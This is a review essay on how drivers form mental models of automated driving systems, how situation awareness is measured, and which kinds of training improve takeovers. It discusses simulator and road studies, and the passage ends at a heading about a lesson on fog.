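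Drivers also judge sensing by how the car moves. In the same study, half of the participants had a car that constantly steered towards the centre of the lane, and the others had one that corrected its course only near the edge. The two ACC systems were similar, yet drivers of the constantly steering car rated its ACC as more suitable on bends (3.5 points against 2.5) and around stopped vehicles. A high price does not explain their confidence, since their car cost about $21,000 and the other about $30,000. Sullivan and Flannagan suspect that the frequent steering made the whole system seem more capable.

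Displays add to the impression. One driver in Novakazi's Study II took a green symbol to mean that everything was fine. The symbol may have shown only that the function was on, not that it could cope with the road ahead.

### Limits that drivers never meet

Experience sometimes corrects these mistakes. Over five trips in Sullivan and Flannagan's study, drivers' ratings of how suitable steering assistance is for roadworks fell by about 0.15 points per trip. Their belief that ACC detects all vehicles did not weaken, however. A driver can feel steering assistance falter where lane markings are poor, but to learn that ACC misses motorcycles, the driver has to come up behind one and see the car fail to slow down.

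Beggiato (2015), in *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, tested what happens to knowledge that experience does not confirm. In a simulator, 51 people drove 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks, all with the same adaptive cruise control (ACC). Beforehand, a third read a correct description of the system, a third read one that left out its problems, and the rest read one that included problems that never occurred. Beggiato and Josef Krems had published early results in 2013.

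The three groups' mental models converged with use towards that of the correctly informed group. Drivers who had read about problems that never occurred tended to drop them from their models. Participants worked on a visual task throughout each drive, and Beggiato took a slower pace on it to mean that the driver expected trouble. Correctly informed drivers worked more slowly on the task before difficult situations, even on the first drive. Drivers who had not read about the problems slowed down on the task only after experiencing them once. Those who had read about problems that never occurred were already less cautious about them on the second drive.

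These drivers were right to forget the problems, which did not exist. But drivers cannot tell a nonexistent problem from a real limit they never encounter. Beggiato's second experiment, on real roads, included such limits. Fifteen drivers new to ACC read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times in two months. Again, the limits they did not encounter tended to fade from their models. *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015), a separate account of this experiment, recommends reminding drivers of the limits periodically.

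Learning, trust and acceptance followed a power law in the road experiment:

performance on drive n = performance on drive 1 × nᵇ

The exponent b sets how fast performance changes. On such a curve, performance changes by the same proportion from the first drive to the second as from the fifth to the tenth. All three measures levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 km. Drivers can therefore feel fully at ease with a system after a few hours, while their knowledge of its rarer limits is fading.

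The simulator results also show that drivers' trust can fall as their knowledge improves. Drivers who had not read about the problems discovered them while driving, which improved their mental models, but their trust fell steadily and did not recover. Correctly informed drivers encountered the same problems and trusted the system more each time.

Drivers learn little from uneventful driving because it gives them nothing to correct. Flimm and Donkin explain in *How Mental Models Constrain What We Learn About*, a conference abstract about choice experiments unrelated to driving, that people learn from mismatches between what they expect and what they observe. What counts as a mismatch depends on what they already think is relevant. In moving traffic, a driver who believes that ACC stops for any obstacle has the same experience as one who knows that it doesn't. Both may also have followed other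 cars to a halt at red lights many times, but only a driver who distinguishes moving from stationary objects will notice that there was always a moving car to follow. In Novakazi's example, a driver may then expect the car to stop at a red light even when there is no car in front.

Some limits are also too rare for most drivers to meet. If a limit comes up on one trip in a thousand, the probability of not meeting it in 500 trips is

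0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

After a year or more of commuting, about six drivers in ten would still have no experience of it.

Owners may learn more than participants in short experiments. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers’ Mental Models* (2022) studied 39 people who had recently bought their first car with ACC. They answered a questionnaire about ACC six times in six months. Their knowledge improved overall, mainly because they learned more about its limits. This is consistent with Beggiato's results, because owners who drive for six months on roads they choose meet more limits than people who repeat one route. The repeated questions about limits may also have prompted some owners to look up the answers.

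Owners with little knowledge did not improve, and some knew less at the end than at the start. One subgroup knew little but was highly confident. These drivers are the least likely to look for information, so experience alone may never correct them.

### How researchers measure mental models

Most of these studies used questionnaires. Metz and colleagues asked people to judge statements about Level 3 as correct or incorrect, and to rate their confidence in each answer. The ratings help to distinguish knowledge from lucky guesses, and confident errors from uncertainty. But a driver might never have considered a statement such as "the system detects motorcycles" on the road. A driver who judges it correctly can recognise a limit when somebody mentions it, but might still not think of it when a motorcycle appears.

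Scores can also mislead. Huang, Yan and He (2023) point out that researchers calculate the percentage of correct answers in different ways, which makes it difficult to compare studies. They propose using two measures from signal detection theory instead. Let H be the share of the car's real abilities that a driver credits it with, and F the share of abilities it lacks that the driver credits it with anyway. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. Then

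sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity measures how well the driver tells real abilities from imaginary ones. A negative bias means that the driver tends to say the car can do things. Two invented drivers show why both figures matter:

| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| H | 90% | 50% |
| F | 50% | 10% |
| Correct answers if half the statements describe real abilities | 70% | 70% |
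| Correct answers if one statement in five does | 58% | 82% |
| d′ | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| c | −0.64 | +0.64 |

The two drivers get the same score on the balanced test, but A is in much more danger because A thinks the car has half of the abilities it lacks. On the test that is mostly about limits, B seems to know far more than A, although both are equally good at telling real abilities from imaginary ones.

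Scenario tests present a situation and ask what would happen next, as in Kim and colleagues' question about who steers after the driver brakes. These tests are closer to driving than general statements are, but respondents have time to think, and the researchers choose which details to mention. The correct answer may also depend on the make of car.

Interviews let drivers describe the car in their own terms, which is how Novakazi learned that drivers think of it as aware. But people can report only what they can put into words, and the researcher has to interpret what they say.

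Observing behaviour avoids this problem. Beggiato's visual task could reveal drivers' expectations without asking about them, although drivers might also work more slowly on the task because traffic was heavy. Novakazi explains that Seppelt and Victor distinguish a general mental model, which comes from sources such as manuals and marketing, from an applied one, which develops through use. What drivers say may differ from what they do because a questionnaire may measure the general model while the applied one guides their behaviour.

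At the end of the AAA Foundation's study, the owners drove in a simulator through situations that ACC might not handle. Their questionnaire scores did not predict how they responded. The researchers attributed this to the small number of participants, which the pandemic had reduced further. When they added data from an earlier study, drivers with better mental models did perform better. That earlier study had included a highly trained group, so the combined result may partly reflect the training as well as the knowledge the questionnaire measures.

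## Situation awareness in automated driving and how it is measured

Situation awareness goes out of date as soon as the traffic moves, whereas a mental model can last for months. The engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection (Zhou, Yang and de Winter, 2021, *Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time*).

### One scene at three levels

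Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself at 60 km/h in the middle lane of a busy motorway. Roadworks begin 400 metres ahead, and the system requests a takeover ten seconds before the car reaches them. The driver looks up from a phone and sees a yellow sign and a van in the right-hand lane with its indicator flashing.

| Level | The road | The automation |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The sign, the van and its indicator | The symbol that shows the automation is active |
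| Comprehension | The van's lane is about to end, so its driver needs a gap | Roadworks lie outside the operational design domain |
| Projection | The van will probably pull in ahead within seconds | The car will request a takeover in about 14 seconds |

At 60 km/h the car reaches the roadworks in 24 seconds. The takeover request comes ten seconds before that, so the driver has 14 seconds to anticipate it.

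Any experienced driver can work out what the van will do, but nothing on the road shows that roadworks lie outside the automation's domain or that the car gives ten seconds' notice. The driver has to know these things already, so comprehension and projection of the automation depend on a mental model of it. Without one, a driver can read the sign and predict the van's move correctly but still be surprised by the takeover request.

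A mental model may also help with perception, because the driver knows what to look for. In *Automated Lane Keep assist System*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Shivankar (2021) cites research in which trainee air traffic controllers kept track of only the few facts they needed to anticipate conflicts between aircraft. A driver who knows the car's limits could likewise look up now and then for cones, tunnels or a growing gap ahead.

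### Measuring what a driver is aware of

The best-known test is the situation awareness global assessment technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes a driving simulation without warning and asks the driver questions about it, such as where the nearest car is and what it is about to do. The answers are right or wrong, so the score does not depend on how aware drivers think they are.

Freezing the scene is impossible on a real road, and it can alter the situation awareness being measured. Zhou and colleagues cite a takeover study whose researchers decided against SAGAT because the interruptions might bring inattentive drivers back to the driving task. Answers about a frozen scene also depend on memory. In another experiment they cite, people watched six dials with moving pointers. Their performance correlated more closely with whether they had looked at the right dial at the right moment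 than with their answers to questions asked during freezes.

A related method asks people to rebuild the scene. Zhou and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment in which 32 people each watched 33 clips of motorway traffic, filmed as if from an automated car and lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the other vehicles on a plan of the road and indicated whether each was faster or slower than their own. The researchers converted the errors in number, position and speed to scores between 0 and 1 and averaged them:

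awareness = (number score + position score + speed score) ÷ 3

The choice to weight the three scores equally can hide a dangerous gap. Someone who scores 0.9 for number, 0.9 for position and 0.3 for speed gets 0.7 overall, the same as someone who scores 0.7 on all three. But the first person knows where most of the cars are and has little idea which are closing in, so their projection is poor.

Self-rating scales are much easier to use. In the situation awareness rating technique (SART), drivers rate how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they had to give. The score is

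awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Zhou and colleagues point out that drivers cannot report what they have not noticed, and the SART formula, understanding − (demand − supply), can make this problem worse. Suppose two drivers rate each item from 1 to 7. The first has missed a motorcycle coming up behind. The road seems quiet, so this driver rates understanding at 6, demand at 2 and supply at 5, and scores 6 − (2 − 5) = 9. The second is watching the motorcycle, rates the same items at 5, 6 and 6, and scores 5 − (6 − 6) = 5. The first driver knows less but gets the higher score, while a freeze question about the motorcycle would rank the second driver higher. Drivers also usually fill in SART after the task, so a takeover that happened to go well may raise their opinion of how much they had understood.

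Eye tracking doesn't interrupt drivers or rely on their opinions. Cameras can continuously record where the driver looks, for how long and in what order, even on a real road. But drivers can look at something without understanding it. In the test-track studies described earlier, some drivers crashed into an obstacle they were looking at. Zhou and colleagues also cite a study in which glances at the road, taken alone, predicted readiness to take over with only about 60 per cent accuracy.

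A fuller set of eye data gives a better estimate of the scene-rebuilding score. Zhou and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on measures such as the number of glances at each mirror, the length of fixations and changes in pupil size. Its estimates correlated with the actual scores at 0.72, so they accounted for about half of the variation. The participants were 22 to 29 years old and watched clips on a desktop monitor, so the model might do worse with older people in a moving car.

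The scene-rebuilding score covers only the other vehicles. A driver could get full marks without knowing whether the automation was on, let alone when it would request a takeover. A freeze question could test that knowledge, but only if the experimenter thinks to ask it.

### What automation does to awareness

Joost de Winter and colleagues reviewed simulator and road studies in 2014 and found that drivers of automated cars could be more aware of their surroundings than manual drivers if they were motivated or instructed to look for objects. When they did something else instead, their awareness fell below that of manual drivers. Drivers of highly automated cars tended to do other things, completing more than two and a half times as many tasks on an in-car display as they did when driving manually.

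Automation frees the driver's attention, and its effect on situation awareness depends on where that attention goes. At Level 2 it should stay on the road, but keeping it there gets harder as the system proves reliable. In a road study cited by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, people new to Level 2 automation reported that, as they used it for longer, they did more secondary activities and felt less uncomfortable about not monitoring it closely.

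Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment by Kathrin Zeeb and colleagues in which drivers busy with another task were physically ready soon after the takeover request, but handled the takeover markedly worse than drivers without one.

In the simulator study *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), the type of hazard affected how people controlled the car more than secondary tasks did. Drivers encountered either a pedestrian or a crashed vehicle while they did nothing else, held a conversation or performed a memory task. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres, and the crash to faster and steadier ones. One possible reason is that a pedestrian requires more projection, since the driver has to guess where they will walk, while a crashed vehicle stays still. Azimi and colleagues measured vehicle control, rated workload, heart rate, skin conductance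 and brain activity, so this explanation in terms of awareness is an inference.

The choice of tasks also matters. Watching a film may impair a driver's perception far more than having a conversation, because a film takes the driver's eyes off the road, while a conversation takes up thought but leaves the eyes free.

### How long awareness takes to return

A 2017 laboratory study by Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and de Winter used the scene-rebuilding method to measure how quickly people can take in a traffic scene with no prior knowledge of it. Participants placed the surrounding cars more accurately after longer clips, but this improvement levelled off at about 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgement of the cars' relative speeds was still improving at 20 seconds, the longest clip. A driver with a seven-second time budget may therefore learn roughly where the other cars are before reaching the obstacle,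 but not how fast they are moving. The participants only had to watch, while a driver in a real takeover also has to steer.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Linda Pipkorn and colleagues that found a similar result in drivers' eye movements on real roads. Drivers' attention to the road took at least 15 seconds after a takeover request to return to the level of normal manual driving. That is at least five seconds longer than the standard ten seconds in UN Regulation 157, and at 130 km/h a car covers 542 metres in 15 seconds. But an unusual gaze pattern is weaker evidence of poor situation awareness than a wrong answer, because a driver who checks the mirrors more than usual after a takeover may be catching up efficiently.

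Drivers can take even longer to regain steady control of the car. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. Gruden and colleagues more recently found that steering and speed stabilised in eight to ten seconds, but they used a city road and a different test of stability, so the difference is weak evidence of whether drivers have improved.

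Merat and colleagues also compared two ways of ending the automation. When it switched off at regular intervals, drivers looked at the centre of the road more and, after about ten seconds, steered more steadily than when it switched off because they had been looking away. This fits the idea that expecting a takeover helps, but much of the difference could be explained by the second group having just looked away.

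### Whether awareness improves the takeover

If situation awareness matters, drivers with more of it should take over better. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) tested this in a Delft simulator for *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*. Each of 57 drivers took over nine times on a two-lane motorway, and each request came seven seconds before the car would have hit a crash ahead. Traffic varied from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre. Until the request, participants watched a box move around a display and pressed a button when its position matched the current target or the target from one or two steps earlier.

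The researchers measured awareness with eye tracking and questions based on SART. They also measured "spare capacity", or how capable drivers felt of handling the takeover minus how demanding they found it. They then trained a model to predict each aspect of the takeover from driver characteristics such as age, experience and driving style, and checked how much adding awareness or spare capacity reduced its typical error.

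| What the model predicted | Error reduction from awareness | Error reduction from spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the takeover button | 9.2% | 2.8% (not significant) |
| Time to look at the road | 9.7% | 1.2% (not significant) |
| Time to first conscious steering or pedal input | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Driver's own rating of the risk | 13.0% | 25.9% |
| Driver's satisfaction with the takeover | 16.3% | 37.1% |
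| Largest steering angle | 3.4% (not significant) | 10.0% |
| Hardest braking | 2.6% (not significant) | 13.1% |

Awareness mattered most for drivers' first reactions. More alert drivers pressed the button sooner, and those who often glanced at the road looked back at it sooner. Once the model included spare capacity, awareness added almost nothing to the prediction of how well they then drove. Neither measure significantly improved the prediction of the shortest time to collision, arguably the study's most direct indicator of danger.

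Awareness may still matter after the first second. The two measures overlap, because the SART questions about spare attention and the spare-capacity questions both measure what a driver has left after meeting the demands of the situation. Drivers also rated their capability after each takeover, so a clumsy takeover may have lowered the rating, rather than low capability making the takeover clumsy. Liang and colleagues predicted outcomes from measurements without manipulating awareness, so their results cannot establish the direction of cause.

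The experiment also reveals little about anticipation. The researchers excluded 16 takeovers in which the driver had taken control before the request or forgotten to press the button. Excluding them was reasonable for a study of reactions, but some of those drivers may have anticipated the request.

Eye data is hard to interpret. In this experiment, longer and more frequent checks of the side mirrors were associated with sharper steering, and the researchers treated them as a sign of low spare capacity, although a driving examiner would consider them good practice.

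### Eight driving assessors in a simulated Level 3 car

The Dutch licensing authority, CBR, will need to decide what to test if learners start taking their driving tests in Level 3 cars. Bazilinskyy and colleagues therefore asked eight CBR assessors, who train new examiners, to supervise a car and say aloud what they were thinking.

The assessors sat in the back of a Renault Espace, behind a partition, with a dummy steering wheel and pedals. A screen showed a live view of the road ahead, and two small monitors replaced the door mirrors. A tablet turned blue when the automation was active, orange for a non-urgent takeover request and red for an urgent one. A professional driver in the front imitated an automated lane keeping system that worked in traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Assessors pressed two buttons on the dummy wheel to simulate taking control, but the professional kept driving.

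The sessions took place on congested Dutch roads in November 2024 and lasted 73 minutes on average after practice. The experimenters issued 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests, four of which had escalated from non-urgent ones. The assessors also took over 43 times without a request.

Drivers often wanted to know why the car had made a takeover request. One considered the speed limit, but ruled it out because traffic was still below 60 km/h. Another wondered whether the system had reacted to a motorcyclist, or whether they had missed something else. A third looked for the cause and asked, "What am I doing wrong?" These drivers had perceived the request but could not comprehend it, so they did not know what to do first. A driver has to find the hazard if the request means that one is close, but only needs to resume normal driving if the approved stretch of road is about to end.

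Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggest that a driving test should check whether candidates can identify the reason for a takeover request, or at least look for it. This makes sense for roadworks or a tunnel, but an internal fault has no visible cause on the road, and a driver who keeps searching for one loses some of the time available to take over. Some requests in the study also had no discoverable reason, because the experimenters could issue them at random, and this design caused part of the assessors' confusion.

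When assessors took over without a request, they did so mostly because of other road users. They stepped in when the car left a large gap, held up the traffic behind or needed to change lanes to keep moving. One doubted that the car would close the gap ahead fast enough and took over to avoid puzzling other drivers. A large enough gap would also have triggered an urgent request, so this assessor may have pre-empted one. However, the assessor acted out of courtesy and didn't mention the system's limits.

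The assessors kept checking the road and mirrors, much as Level 2 drivers must, even though the instructions allowed them to look away. One briefly looked at a phone. They also had to keep track of the automation. One described quickly and almost unconsciously checking whether they or the car was driving. Another pressed the buttons too early and thought the system had not responded.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that the assessors maintained their situation awareness. They based this on what the assessors said, and did not freeze the scene or score the assessors' knowledge of it. Thinking aloud also encourages people to look for things to talk about. Two assessors doubted that they were typical. One attributed his alertness to his profession, and the other thought ordinary drivers would check their mirrors less.

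Test conditions also varied, because four experimenters applied the rules for requests differently and the search for traffic jams sometimes took the car onto roads with traffic lights, where such a system would not normally operate. The hidden driver drove throughout, so the study cannot show how well the assessors would have handled the car after a takeover.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a language model, sorted the transcripts into themes, and a researcher checked the quotations against the recordings. Three other models produced between four and eight themes with similar content. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all four models were given the same prompt, to look for "human requirements during transitions of control", so it is unsurprising that wanting to know the reason for a takeover request was classed as a requirement.

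### Strong and weak mental models in a Delft simulator

The assessors were experts in driving but had no special knowledge of the automation. Shivankar tested the link between mental models and awareness more directly by giving two groups different training on the same Level 3 lane-keeping system.

Seven people read a short description of the display, the time available to take over, and the conditions that could end the automation (bad weather or a fault). The other seven also learned the speed limit, how the car keeps its distance and what it does at bends and roadworks. Animations showed them how to judge fog by the number of lane markings they could see. On three consecutive days, both groups then did the same four simulated drives: one in clear weather, one in fog, one with two takeover requests and one with two emergency stops.

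The detailed training produced a modest advantage on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 1. The group that received it averaged about 0.79 after training and 0.86 after the third day, compared with about 0.73 and 0.79 for the other group.

Shivankar inferred awareness from a side task, as Beggiato had done. Participants touched the half of a tablet that contained the largest circle, and a slower pace supposedly meant more attention to the road. The group with brief training completed 217 of these tasks on average (0.96 per second) and the group with detailed training completed 167 (0.73 per second), compared with 1.43 per second when people did nothing else. Shivankar concluded that better training had led to better awareness.

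The measure is indirect, because a person who stops touching the tablet is not necessarily looking at the road. The statistics are also weaker than they appear. Shivankar reports a t value of 3.91, which would make the difference highly significant. With the reported standard deviations of 109 and 86 and seven people in each group, the calculation gives

t = (217 − 167) ÷ √(109²/7 + 86²/7) ≈ 0.95

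when a value of about 2.2 is the usual threshold. The published figure probably counts every drive as a separate observation, although the same 14 people produced them all. Averaging each person's drives first would reduce the spread and raise the value somewhat, but a few naturally slow participants could still account for the whole difference.

The groups also did not differ reliably in how they handled the takeover requests and emergency stops. Both slowed down on the side task by similar amounts during the first request and the emergency stops. The group with detailed training braked sooner at the first request, but the other group reacted faster and braked harder at the second. Shivankar suggests that the better-informed drivers knew they had ten seconds and saw no need to hurry, in which case a slower response would be a sign of understanding. Participants could respond only by braking,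 so the experiment could not show whether either group would have chosen a better manoeuvre.

Shivankar recommends eye tracking or freeze questions for future work. Different scenarios would also help. The fog never became thick enough to stop the automation, and both takeover requests came from simulated system faults, so drivers who had learned to judge visibility from lane markings could not have used that knowledge to predict either request.

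## What to teach: how sensors fail, which road scenes are hard, or the driver's duties

Shivankar's detailed lesson mixed several kinds of content, so even a large effect would not have shown which of them mattered. Few researchers have tested them separately. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025) wrote that little was still known about which features make training effective.

Drivers could be taught about fog in at least three ways. A functional description explains what the system cannot sense or do, for example that it needs to detect the lane markings and fog hides them. A scenic description names the road scene in which the driver will meet the limit, so the driver learns only that the car may stop driving itself in thick fog. An instructor could also leave out the limits and teach the driver's duties, such as being ready to take control. Functional descriptions come closest to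 teaching drivers what the car senses, but they have done poorly in experiments.

### Functional and scenic descriptions compared

Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki (2020), in *Effect of instructing system limitations on the intervening behavior of drivers*, compared the two kinds of description in a driving simulator with a Level 2 system. Their 96 participants had never used driving automation and were 56 years old on average. Half received functional descriptions of three limits, and the other half received scenic ones. Within each half, 24 drivers were told explicitly that the car might fail to alert them, and the other 24 received only an implicit warning.

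Each driver then completed 12 trials, nine with an event that required a takeover and three without. The researchers had described only three of the eight kinds of event.

| Event described beforehand | Scenic wording | Functional wording | Similar events not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, with visibility under 40 metres | "Visual field becomes worse due to deep fog" | "System does not work when traffic lines are not sensed" | Undetectable lane markings, heavy snow |
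| Lane closed with pylons because of fallen objects | "Highway lane is closed due to objects on the road" | "System cannot recognize static objects on the road" | Lane closed with pylons for construction, lane blocked by a stopped car |
| Expressway junction | "Car approaches an expressway junction" | "System cannot change lanes automatically" | A lane that ends |

The car issued alerts for fog, snow, missing markings, junctions and ending lanes, but not for the three kinds of lane closure, which were silent failures.

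Drivers who had received scenic descriptions took 2.0 seconds on average to intervene, compared with 2.3 seconds for those who had received functional descriptions. That difference is small, less than 7 metres of travel at 80 km/h, but the scenic group failed to intervene safely in 5 per cent of events, compared with 12 per cent for the functional group.

Scenic descriptions were most useful when combined with the explicit warning, including when the alert failed. Functional descriptions combined with the same warning had a worse effect. These drivers' glances and interview answers suggested that they were prone to rely too much on the automation, even though the researchers had told them outright that it might fail without an alert. Perhaps people who have learned three things a system cannot do assume it can do everything else.

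These results fit poorly with the view that drivers should learn what the car senses. A driver taught the functional description of fog has to notice the fog, realise that it also hides the lane markings from the car, remember that the system needs those markings, and conclude that it is time to take over. A driver taught the scenic description only has to notice the fog and remember what it means. In *Effects of system information on drivers’ behavior in transition*, a set of slides about the research project, Itoh similarly explains that ordinary drivers who know the car cannot steer without seeing the lane still find it hard to picture when they would have to act. Pylons may be even harder, because drivers can see them clearly and have little reason to think of them as "static objects".

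Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues, in *Should I take over?*, also found no benefit from system knowledge. They showed 28 people videos of a partially automated car driving in a city. One group received information about the system's functions and limitations, and the other received none. Participants pressed a button on the steering wheel when they thought the car could no longer cope. The informed group was no better at deciding when to take over, even though the researchers had used the same system descriptions to determine which videos required a takeover.

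*Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023) reports that Boelhouwer and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of applying structural information, such as how the sensors work, to different situations. However, the experiment was small. If each group had 14 members, it had a good chance of detecting only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so a modest benefit is still possible.

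Neither experiment tested thorough teaching about how sensors work. Three short sentences about a system's functions explain little about how a camera works, and a driver who had seen what fog does to a camera image might draw the right conclusion faster.

### Whether the scenic descriptions gave the answers away

Some drivers heard about deep fog and then encountered it, so the scenic descriptions may have succeeded simply because these drivers recognised the fog.

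The overall averages do not rule this out. Suppose the eight kinds of event counted equally and the scenic wording helped only with the three that the researchers had described. To produce an overall advantage of 7 percentage points, the advantage on those three would have to be

7 × 8 ÷ 3 ≈ 19 percentage points

which is large but possible.

But a driver who reasoned carefully from the three functional descriptions could have predicted all eight events in the test, whereas the scenic descriptions named only three. Snow and worn paint both prevent the system from sensing lines, pylons and stopped cars are both static objects, and a system that cannot change lanes cannot deal with a lane that ends.

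Itoh predicted that drivers who understood a functional description would apply it to new situations, at least if they were younger, and that scenic descriptions would help only in the scenes drivers had learned about. But the drivers given scenic descriptions did better overall. They may have applied what they learned to scenes that looked similar, since heavy snow looks rather like fog and one closed lane looks like another. This would not help with a limit such as Drive Pilot's need for a vehicle in front, which has no distinctive appearance.

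A manufacturer also gives the lesson precisely to name the scenes that will come up. The objection matters for scenes that nobody thought to name, especially silent failures, in which the car makes no takeover request. The evidence on such scenes is mixed. Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki report that explicit warnings and scenic descriptions helped drivers deal with failures. But in Itoh's slides (whose statistics imply about 160 participants rather than 96), many drivers did not respond properly to pylons when no request came, whichever kind of description they had received. The researchers had not told those drivers what the car might fail to detect, and Itoh concludes that explanations of such cases should be as concrete as possible.

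### A few scenes or all of them

If scenes are the right thing to teach, a longer list might seem better. Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki (2021), in *How Does Explanation-Based Knowledge Influence Driver Take-Over in Conditional Driving Automation?*, tested this with a Level 3 system and 100 people who had never used automated driving. Itoh's slides describe the groups, each of which had ten drivers aged 50 or under and ten aged 60 or over. Every group received the information given to the previous one, plus something more:

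1. The system drives automatically on expressways.
2. There are situations in which you need to take over.
3. Take over when this message appears.
4. You need to take over in certain typical scenes, for example when the car approaches its exit.
5. These are all the situations in which you may have to take over.

Participants did a visual search task while the car drove. The first takeover request came at a junction, ten seconds before the automation ended.

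Explaining the request to drivers reduced their average response time at this first request from 5.48 seconds to 3.62. The difference of 1.86 seconds is nearly a fifth of the time budget, and a car at 80 km/h travels 41 metres in that time. Teaching typical scenes contributed to a rise in successful interventions from 55 per cent to 95 per cent. The whole improvement cannot be attributed to the scenes, because the information was cumulative and drivers who knew the scenes also knew what the message meant. In Itoh's chart of the younger drivers, the three best-informed groups have similar results, which suggests that the scenes mattered mostly to older drivers.

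Here too, the training may have told drivers what the test would contain, since the example was an exit and the first event was a junction. But drivers who had learned a few typical scenes also took over better than drivers who had learned all of them, even in critical situations and ones that the researchers had not explained. If drivers had merely recognised what they had heard about, those who learned the full list should have done better. A long list may be harder to remember, or drivers may lose time searching it for the scene in front of them.

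The explanations helped less as drivers experienced more takeover requests, but they still helped. An explanation therefore matters most for the first few requests, when an owner has little experience to rely on.

The results held up outside the simulator. Zhou, Kamijo and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of explanation-based knowledge regarding system functions and driver's roles*, tested 32 younger drivers (average age 37) and 24 older drivers (average age 71) on a track. Half of each age group learned only that they might occasionally have to take control. The rest also learned what the alert looked and sounded like, and heard examples of situations that would trigger it. At every takeover request, more of the better-informed drivers took control successfully. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the examples from that of the explanation of the alert, but it does show that drivers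 benefit from learning more than that they might have to take control.

### The driver's duties

The wording of such a notice also matters. In another experiment in Itoh's slides, some drivers of a Level 2 car were told that "the system may malfunction" and others that "you may have to take over". The second wording led drivers to take hold of the wheel more than a second sooner after a request. A system fault with no visible sign on the road caused the request, so knowing about cameras or fog would not have helped.

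DeGuzman and Donmez (2022), in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, proposed focusing training on the driver's responsibility. They studied two advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS), ACC and lane-keeping assistance. They compared two videos, each about eight minutes long, in online sessions with 62 Canadian drivers, about half of whom had used both systems before.

The limitation-focused video covered 20 situations in which ACC might not work and 21 in which lane keeping might not. The responsibility-focused video covered only two, a slower car cutting in and the lane markings disappearing, and showed each one twice. In the first version the driver is looking at a phone and crashes, and in the second the driver is watching the road and takes control in time.

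Participants watched 16 dashcam clips before the training, immediately after it and again at least four weeks later. They described what they would do in each situation if both systems were on. In half of the clips, the driver needed to take over.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they told these clips from the others or in a test of the systems' limits, so the 39 extra situations brought no measurable gain. Straight after the limitation-focused video, people tended to say they would take over whether or not it was necessary, although this had worn off by the follow-up. They also trusted the systems less in situations the systems could handle.

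Fifteen people in the limitation-focused group complained that there were too many limitations. Seven of the group's 16 newcomers had become less interested in using the systems, compared with about one person in eight in the other groups, but this difference was not statistically significant. Knowing where the systems might fail made two other newcomers more comfortable doing something else in situations that weren't on the list of limitations, and one compared those situations to a green light. Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki suspected the same kind of over-reliance in drivers given functional descriptions.

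DeGuzman then tested behaviour in a simulator with 40 drivers. Thirteen had watched each video and 14 had no training. All drove with a monitor that displayed a warning after they had looked away from the road for three seconds and beeped after four. A tablet offered a distracting task, which was to scroll through phrases. Each driver faced eight events in which a vehicle ahead braked or cut in, and ACC could handle only half of them. Both videos had covered vehicles cutting in, but not sudden braking.

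Before any sign of trouble, drivers who had watched the responsibility-focused video made 65 per cent fewer long glances at the tablet (three seconds or longer) than the limitation-focused group, and 75 per cent fewer than untrained drivers. When they took over, they did so sooner than either of the other groups. Drivers who had watched the limitation-focused video did no better than untrained drivers in attention or takeovers.

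DeGuzman and colleagues' journal article on the experiment, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), reports that untrained drivers also took over sooner than those with limitation-focused training, so it is uncertain whether responsibility-focused training is better than no training. The thesis tests more than 20 measures on 40 people, so a few differences of this size could arise by chance. Training also had no significant effect on whether people took over or on the study's overall measure of safety, which was how close they came to the vehicle ahead.

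### When to expect trouble

Drivers don't learn when to expect trouble from being told they have a general duty to watch the road. Some of the test-track drivers described earlier were watching the road and still crashed. At Level 3, drivers don't have a duty to watch the road.

The experiments support this objection. In both Level 3 studies, drivers who learned only that they might have to take over did worse than those who also knew the alert and some typical scenes. DeGuzman's simulator results also support it. When vehicles cut in, drivers who had watched the responsibility-focused video had 4.7 times the odds of acting or preparing to act before the event became unmistakable, compared with drivers who had no training, although the plausible range runs from 1.6 to 13.8. The video had shown vehicles cutting in but not sudden braking, for which there was no such improvement.

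Besides teaching duties, the responsibility-focused video also showed two road scenes and what would happen to an inattentive driver in each, while the limitation-focused video listed 41. In that respect, DeGuzman's comparison resembles the one between typical scenes and a full list, and it had the same result. DeGuzman suggests adding some information about limits to responsibility-focused training, and cites a simulator study by Zheng and colleagues in which people used ACC more after learning about both their own role and ACC's limits than after learning about the limits alone.

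Information about sensors has a place in such a lesson because it may persuade people to pay attention, even if it does not tell them when to take over. Both of DeGuzman's online videos explained that the systems use cameras and other sensors, and showed how far ahead ACC can detect a vehicle. Among people who watched the responsibility-focused video and said they would do fewer distracting things at the wheel, seven gave the sensors' limited capabilities as a reason and only three mentioned the driver's role.

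### A short lesson about fog

For a Level 3 car, a lesson that follows this evidence might read:

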